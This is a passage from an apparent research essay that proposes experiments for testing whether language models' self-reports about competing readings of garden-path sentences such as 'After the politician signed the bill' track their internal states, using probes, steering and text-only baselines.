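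Even a model with access to its state may report the wrong state, because it has to process the question before it can answer. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi measured how much this matters for ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each held 100 conversations, and after every reply the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 9. They read a probe for the rated state twice, first over the reply before the question and then at the token where the model began its answer.

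The probe's reading had a significant positive link with the model's rating in 13 of 32 combinations of model and state before the question, and in 19 after it. In those combinations, the probe explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings before the question and 13.6 per cent after it. Martorell and Bianchi also compared the reading after the question with one taken at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, where nobody had asked for a rating. The question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much, so the shift does not come from mentioning feelings.

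The higher figure may overstate how well the ratings reflect the internal state, because the model is already preparing a number at the token where the answer begins. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may therefore partly detect the rating itself. Larger models were no better at reporting their state before the question.

A garden-path fragment has an advantage here because a question asked after it cannot change the activations at "bill", only the state from which the model answers. Ding's experiments show that these earlier activations can still influence later text, although Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that their models drew on earlier states when giving ratings.

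Researchers should therefore measure the competition at "bill" and again where the answer begins. If the report matches only the second measurement, the model probably analysed the fragment again in response to the question. Putting the question before the fragment would make the results harder to interpret, because the question could change how the model reads the fragment.

Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models to rate the user's state. The models' ratings of themselves were linked to their ratings of the user almost as closely as to their ratings of "the assistant", which is another name for themselves. Researchers could run the same check on ambiguous items by asking how unsure the model was about "the bill" and, separately, how unsure a typical reader would be. If steering changes both answers equally, or changes neither, there is little reason to think the first answer is about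 the model. Nisbett and Wilson used much the same comparison when they asked outsiders to guess what had influenced a participant's judgement.

### Shared machinery for deciding and reporting

Inserting concepts into a model disturbs it in ways that never occur in normal use. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for signs of grounding without such disturbances. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 invented characters, for example between two hotels that differ in room size, noise level and other features. For each character, the researchers drew five hidden weights at random, one per feature. The training examples contained only choices and never mentioned the weights.

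In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much weight it gave to each feature. The weights were random, so the model could not work them out from common sense about hotels. Early in training, the model's choices already followed the hidden weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with those behind its actual choices. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had become good at reporting its preferences without any practice in reporting them. Atkinson and colleagues call accurate reports "faithful" and treat grounding as a separate question.

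To investigate grounding, they trained a small add-on to both the early and late versions of the model for each of a series of new characters. This produced 32 pairs of models that made equally good choices but differed sharply in the accuracy of their reports. They used slopes, much as Hanna and Mueller did for features, to estimate how much each part of the add-on contributed to the choices and to the reports. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others.

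The layers involved in each task also fit this result. Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 of 64 in both the accurate and inaccurate models. Contributions to choosing also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate models, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. An intervention supported the same conclusion. Atkinson and colleagues switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of that behaviour.

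The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so a single score isn't enough to determine whether a particular model's reports are grounded. All the accurate models were built on the late version and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so some of the difference could come from the longer training rather than grounding. Atkinson and colleagues add that a model with accurate reports and a low score might be confabulating correctly.

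Hanna and Mueller found almost no overlap between the features that influenced Gemma 2's preferred continuation of garden-path sentences and those that influenced its answers to comprehension questions. Researchers could repeat the comparison with a question about the model's own uncertainty. Some overlap would be likely anyway, because predicting the next word and discussing the sentence both require processing "signed" and "the bill". A fair test would check whether the overlap is greater for "How unsure were you?" than for "Is this sentence ambiguous?"

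Overlap alone would also not show whether the model was reporting its internal state at the time or a lasting tendency. Singh and colleagues note that a model may report a lasting trait, such as a preference for quiet hotels, by retrieving a stored fact about itself. Similarly, a model could have a lasting tendency to expect an object after "signed" and report that tendency when asked about a particular fragment. Steering the activations at "bill" could distinguish the two. If steering changes how the model continues the sentence but not how unsure it says it was, the report describes the tendency rather than the model's state on that occasion.

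## How the full experiment would run, and what each outcome would show

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, have come closest to comparing a model's statements about ambiguity with its internal state. They paired ambiguous sentences with rewrites that allow only one reading, and used the average difference between a model's activations on the two as an "ambiguity direction". They then steered seven models along this direction and asked whether each sentence was ambiguous. Steering should affect the answers more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, so they calculated:

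selectivity = average shift for ambiguous sentences − average shift for clear sentences

The shift is the change in log P("Yes") − log P("No") between steering away from ambiguity and steering towards it. If it averaged 0.8 for ambiguous sentences and 0.5 for clear ones, the selectivity would be the difference, 0.3. Nikas and colleagues found that steering was only weakly selective.

The text stayed the same, so the answers must have depended on the activations. But the question was about the sentence, not the model, and nobody measured how strongly the model represented each reading. The prompts used to find the direction brought up ambiguity, so the direction may partly represent preparing to answer "yes". The researchers also chose the layer with the highest selectivity, which makes a small positive value more likely even by chance.

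Nobody has run the full experiment, but researchers could assemble it from parts that others have tested.

### Sentences and models

The sentences should be new, so that a model cannot repeat a textbook's commentary on them. The versions of each sentence should differ by a single word, such as "signed" or "rejected", so that neither version has added text. *FinInteract* (2026), by contrast, compares activations for ambiguous financial questions with activations for the same questions plus clarifying context, and cautions that the difference may partly reflect the added text.

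Researchers also have to check every sentence in every model. *Darkness Visible* (2026) tested GPT-2 on pairs such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the ambiguous version, which replaces "struggled" with "scratched". In five of the first ten pairs, surprisal at the chosen word was lower in the ambiguous version, the opposite of a garden-path effect. The choice of word may explain much of this. When the word was a past-tense verb ("took", "prescribed" or "searched"), surprisal was 2.4 to 9.4 higher in the ambiguous version. Most of the other words, such as "in", "on" and "standing", could continue the noun phrase under either reading.

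The two readings must also lead to different next words if researchers want to measure them from the output. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) describes a case where the next word is "he" whether the pronoun refers to John or Bill, so the probability of "he" doesn't show which man the model is referring to.

The model has to be open because the experiment needs its activations. It also has to be capable enough to answer questions about itself. The OLMo models have the further advantage that twins trained on the same data already exist.

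The number of sentences needed depends on how strong a correlation researchers expect. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with behavioural and internal signals. An experiment would need about 1,060 sentences for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that small, but only about 85 for a correlation of 0.3.

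### Measuring competition before the question

Researchers can start from the two probabilities that Hanna and Mueller compared, that of a comma for the object reading and that of "was" for the subject reading. They can turn these into shares and calculate the entropy of the shares:

share of object reading = p(comma) / [p(comma) + p("was")]

competition = −Σ share × log₂(share)

The sum runs over the two readings. Competition is 0 bits if one reading has the whole share and 1 bit if the two have equal shares. All the numbers in this table are invented.

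| Fragment | p(comma) | p("was") | Object share | Subject share | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.81 bits |
| After the politician rejected the bill | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 bits |
| After the politician arrived the bill | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |

Competition falls sharply when "rejected" replaces "signed", as it should. But it is highest for "arrived", which allows only one structure. This could easily happen in practice, because Hanna and Mueller found that with verbs like "arrived", Pythia's average preference for the comma over "was" fell to about zero but did not reverse. A comma after "bill" can also begin an aside, as in "the bill, which was long", so it doesn't always mean that the bill is an object.

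Suppose the model says that it leaned 70 per cent towards the object reading of the "signed" fragment and 30 per cent towards the subject reading. The entropy of this answer is 0.88 bits, close to the measured 0.81. However, the reverse answer, 30 per cent object and 70 per cent subject, has the same entropy, so researchers have to compare the shares as well.

They should not read much into a difference of five percentage points, because the shares only approximate the weights of the readings. Each probability depends on two things:

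p(comma) = weight of object reading × p(comma | object reading)

p("was") = weight of subject reading × p("was" | subject reading)

If the object reading gives a comma a probability of 0.15 and the subject reading gives "was" a probability of 0.20, then weights of 0.8 for the object reading and 0.2 for the subject reading produce the values in the table. If those probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce the same values. The model's answer of 70 per cent lies between the two weights for the object reading, 80 and 60 per cent.

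Comparing many fragments avoids some of this problem. Taking logarithms separates the weights from the rest:

log [p(comma) / p("was")] = log [weight of object / weight of subject] + log [p(comma | object) / p("was" | subject)]

If the last term is similar for all the fragments, it shifts every measurement by about the same amount. Researchers can then test whether the model's stated odds rise and fall with the measured odds, even if they cannot tell whether any single answer is exactly right. They should also report the total probability behind the shares, because shares based on a total near zero would mean little. For the "signed" fragment, the total is 0.16.

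### A second internal measure

The "arrived" example shows why a second measure has to agree with the first. A probe at "bill" is a good candidate for that second measure. Ding trained probes to tell objects from subjects using only noun phrases without a comma before them. In all seven models tested, the probes correctly classified 96 to 99 per cent of noun phrases after a comma, so they had learned more than whether a comma was present.

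Ding's probes would need retraining for this experiment. Their training examples of objects included "the deer" in "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods". A left-to-right model has the same activations at "deer" here as in the garden-path sentence, so the probes have learned to label an ambiguous noun phrase as an object. Researchers should instead train them on verbs like "rejected", which needs an object, and "arrived", which can't take one, then test them on verbs like "signed", which can be used either way.

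Researchers could first try the method on the grammar-based models that Timkey and colleagues used. These models assign an explicit probability to each structure, so researchers could add up the probabilities for each reading and see how well the shares and the probe recover the totals. In an ordinary language model, the two measures should at least rank the fragments similarly. Steering towards the subject reading at "bill" should also shift both measures.

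A third measurement could show whether the model recognises the ambiguity in addition to representing both readings. *U-Space* (2026) compares ambiguous prompts with closely matched clear ones. One ambiguous prompt describes a morning van and an evening van and then gives how full "it" was, and the clear version replaces "it" with "the morning van". The average difference in activations, translated into words, gives "ambiguous", "uncertain" and "depending", among others. A direction like this might link the competition between readings to the model's report of it. It cannot replace the other measures, because it does not show which readings compete or how strong each one is.

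### Asking about the model and about a reader

After the fragment, the researchers would name both readings and ask the model how it had divided its confidence between them when it reached "bill". In a separate run, they would ask how a typical reader would divide theirs. The text is the same in both runs up to the end of the fragment, so the activations at "bill" are the same too. The researchers should take all the measurements from these prompts, because instructions placed before the fragment can change how the model reads it.

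The model should answer at once, without written reasoning that it could then use as evidence. Martorell and Bianchi asked for a digit from 0 to 9 and averaged the digits by the probability the model gave to each:

rating = Σ digit × p(digit)

This can reveal changes too small to show in a single digit. Researchers should also ask the question with the readings in both orders, as Song and colleagues did.

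The two questions are most useful for fragments that the model and people read differently. Researchers can find these fragments by having people complete them. Suppose 80 per cent of people treat "the bill" as the object, but the model's measured share for that reading is 40 per cent. A model with access to its own state should answer about 40 per cent for itself and, if it also knows what people do, about 80 per cent for a reader. If it answers 80 per cent both times, it is probably describing the sentence rather than its own state.

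Such differences should exist. Tang and colleagues found that larger models tend to identify more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question, so even two models can differ in how ambiguous the same text is to them.

### A report about a past state

When the fragment continues with "was sent to the printer", the later words settle the structure, so any question about the model's uncertainty at "bill" is about an earlier state. The activations at "bill" are still available, but the model might not use them when it reports on itself.

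For one kind of self-report, models do seem to use a state from before the question. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in short factual answers. They found that the model gathers information about its confidence at the line break after the answer, then retrieves it when giving the rating. Steering at the line break changed the rating, but steering one token later did not. Replacing the activations at the line break with those from a low-confidence answer lowered a rating that had been high, although the question and answer stayed the same.

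In contrast, Martorell and Bianchi found that their models' ratings of happiness and focus had little connection to the models' state before the question. Perhaps models record their confidence in an answer but not their mood. The two experiments also measured different things in different ways, so we can't use either to predict the results for ambiguity.

Ding's work suggests that the route from earlier text to a model's later output may depend on the model. In one experiment, models read "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", and "Thursday" still influenced what most of them predicted later. In six of nine models, the influence passed through words after the original statement. In the other three, at least part of it came directly from that statement. Researchers who block only the direct route from "bill" to the answer could therefore miss a report that uses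 a summary stored at a later word.

Asking at the end of the fragment avoids most of these complications, since both structures are still possible. But the model may then describe its reading of the fragment at the moment of answering. Asking at the end of the sentence separates the earlier uncertainty from the current one, but lets hindsight affect the report. A model that recognizes the garden path may say that it first took "the bill" as an object because people usually read it that way, whether or not the model did.

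Comparing two endings can expose hindsight:

- After the politician signed the bill was sent to the printer.
- After the politician signed the bill, the senator left.

The two sentences are the same up to "bill", and so are the model's activations there. Its reports about its state at "bill" should therefore be the same too. If the model says it was 50 per cent inclined towards the object reading in the first sentence and 95 per cent in the second, the 45-point difference comes from the ending.

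A question about meaning, such as "Did the politician sign the bill?", cannot replace a question about the model's earlier state. In Ding's experiments, sentences that drew more wrong answers to questions about meaning did not tend to show a stronger trace of the first reading in later text. The correlations were between −0.30 and 0.15.

### What each outcome would show

| Outcome | What the researchers would find | What it would show |
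|---|---|---|
| Match explained by the text | The reports follow competition, but a text-only baseline or a twin's measurements explain this equally well. | The reports are accurate, but there is no sign of privileged access. |
| Match beyond the baselines | The reports predict differences in competition that the baselines miss. | The model probably uses information about its own processing. |
| Report moves under steering | Strengthening one reading at "bill" changes the report in the right direction, with the text unchanged. | The report is grounded, if unrelated changes to the activations do not have the same effect. |
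| Mismatch | The reports do not follow competition. | Several explanations remain possible. |

The first two outcomes differ in how much the reports add to a prediction of competition. If a text-only baseline explains 50 per cent of the variation between fragments, and adding the reports raises this to 56 per cent, the reports add 6 percentage points. A poor baseline would make this gain look larger than it is, so researchers should use the best one they can build. A twin's measurements are especially useful for this because they include most of what a model can learn about "signed" and "bill" from training on the same text.

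Even a clear gain would not show that the report describes the model's state at "bill", because the model could analyse the fragment again when questioned and describe that second analysis. The second analysis would probably resemble the first more closely than any baseline does, because the same model produced both. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports that trained models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that such a model may be simulating what it would do, which requires privileged access but no representation of its own state.

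Steering only at "bill" can help separate these possibilities, because it alters the record of the first analysis but leaves the words in place. Researchers could steer at several strengths. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites one follow-up to Lindsey's work that measured numerical self-reports at increasing strengths, and another that removed the inserted concept before asking for the report and still found an effect.

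In an invented example, steering lowers the measured object share from 75 to 55 and then 35 per cent. If the stated share falls from 70 to 50 and then 30 per cent, the report is grounded and close to accurate. If it falls only from 70 to 66 and then 62 per cent, the report is grounded but greatly understates the change. In both cases, the answer about a typical reader should stay near its original value.

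A report that passes all these tests would be faithful, but it might still lack the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues require for introspection.

### Explaining a mismatch

A mismatch is the result most open to misreading, because "the model cannot report its state" is only one of at least five explanations.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is bad. | Compare the reports with the second internal measure. | The reports follow that measure, which also predicts the effects of steering better. |
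| The question changed the state. | Measure again where the answer begins. | The reports follow the later measurement but not the one at "bill". |
| The competition was already resolved. | Ask at the end of the fragment as well as at the end of the sentence. | The reports match only when the model answers before the disambiguating word. |
| The model has no access. | Replace the activations at "bill" with those from the "rejected" version. | The model's continuation changes, but its report does not. |
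| Training taught a style of answering. | Ask which of two fragments left the model less sure, and steer the components that inflate its confidence. | The model ranks the fragments correctly although its numbers are wrong. |

More than one explanation can be true at once. A question might both change the model's state and prompt a stock reply. Researchers should test the measure first, because if it is unreliable, the other tests can't use it to check the reports.

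Reading the probe where the answer begins requires a control, because Martorell and Bianchi found that even an unrelated question can shift the reading. Researchers should therefore also ask an unrelated question and test whether the answer follows the model's new state more closely when the question is about uncertainty.

Lack of access and a trained style are the hardest explanations to separate, since either can make a model say "95 per cent" every time. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a forecasting model's activations contained well-calibrated confidence, which its stated probabilities distorted. It concludes that the problem lies more in self-report than in self-knowledge, but this goes further than the evidence, because a probe can find information that the model cannot use when it answers.

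Cacioli cites a result from Miao and Ungar that fits either explanation. They found that the direction for how likely an answer is to be correct was at right angles to the direction for stated confidence. A model could therefore change one without changing the other, but the two may still be connected, because later layers can combine them or convert one into the other.

Steering the model's answering style could provide better evidence. Zhao and colleagues steered a few components of Qwen2.5-7B and reduced the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy from 0.647 to 0.068 on one set of questions. On ambiguous fragments, steering would suggest that style had been hiding a usable signal only if the answers began to vary with the competition between readings from one fragment to the next, not if the average gap merely shrank.

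Researchers could also train the model to report measured competition on some fragments, then test it on verbs and sentence types it had not seen. Success would show that the model can learn to make accurate reports, and steering could then show whether those reports are grounded. The original model may still have lacked access to the state, because training might have created the connection between the state and the report. Training might also have taught the model to estimate competition from the words, so the text-only baseline would need the same training examples.

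### From ambiguous sentences to goals and feelings

Such tests matter more widely because some self-reports are far more important than one about "the bill" but much harder to check. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, propose training models on questions about themselves that have known answers. They hope the ability to answer these will carry over to questions about states that could matter morally, such as conscious experiences and desires. Binder and colleagues likewise suggest that researchers may have to rely on generalisation from easily verified reports to ones that are hard to verify.

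Ambiguous sentences would supply many questions of the first kind. If a model reported its competing readings faithfully, that would show that a language model can turn at least one kind of internal state into an accurate statement. Which other states it could report would depend on how it produces its reports. A general process for describing activations might also work for goals, but a process that deals only with uncertainty might work for ambiguous sentence structure and still fail for ambiguous words.

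Existing results give little reason to expect a general process. The model that Macar and colleagues studied almost always detected an inserted "trees" and never detected "monuments". If access can vary that much between two nouns, success with "the bill" is weak evidence of access to a state as different as a goal.

Researchers can test generalisation one step at a time for as long as they have an independent measurement to check the model's reports against. They could train a model to report on garden-path fragments, then test it on homographs, and then on conflicts between two factual answers. Finally, they could test it on preferences they planted themselves, like the hidden weights that Atkinson and colleagues gave to invented characters. Planted preferences are the closest of these to goals, but a model might still report a lasting goal by recalling a stored fact about itself.

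Reports of feelings are even harder to test, because there is no agreed way to measure feelings and no agreement that language models have any. Martorell and Bianchi built their probe for happiness by instructing models to act happy or sad and comparing the activations, so it may measure a cheerful manner rather than happiness. Over ten turns of conversation, the probes for happiness, interest and focus fell on average while the models' ratings of the same states rose. Researchers do not know whether to trust the probes or the ratings. If a similar contradiction arose with an ambiguous sentence, they could investigate it by changing a word or strengthening one reading.

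Training is also more likely to shape what models say about feelings than what they say about ambiguous words. Developers have little reason to teach a model a particular answer about "the bill", but they may well teach it how to answer questions about whether it suffers. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which tests 115 models for trained denial, raises the question of whether training distorts models' self-reports. Perez and Long want developers to limit such influences for this reason. A model could therefore report its competing readings accurately and still give a trained answer about its feelings, whether it denies having them or claims to.

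Failure on ambiguous sentences would not prove that a model's other reports about itself are unreliable, either. Gemma 3 appears to store its confidence in an answer for later use, and it might do so without keeping a comparable record of how it read "the bill". But if a model's reports failed even where researchers could list the possible states and change them at will, anyone relying on its reports about feelings would need separate evidence that those reports were more reliable.
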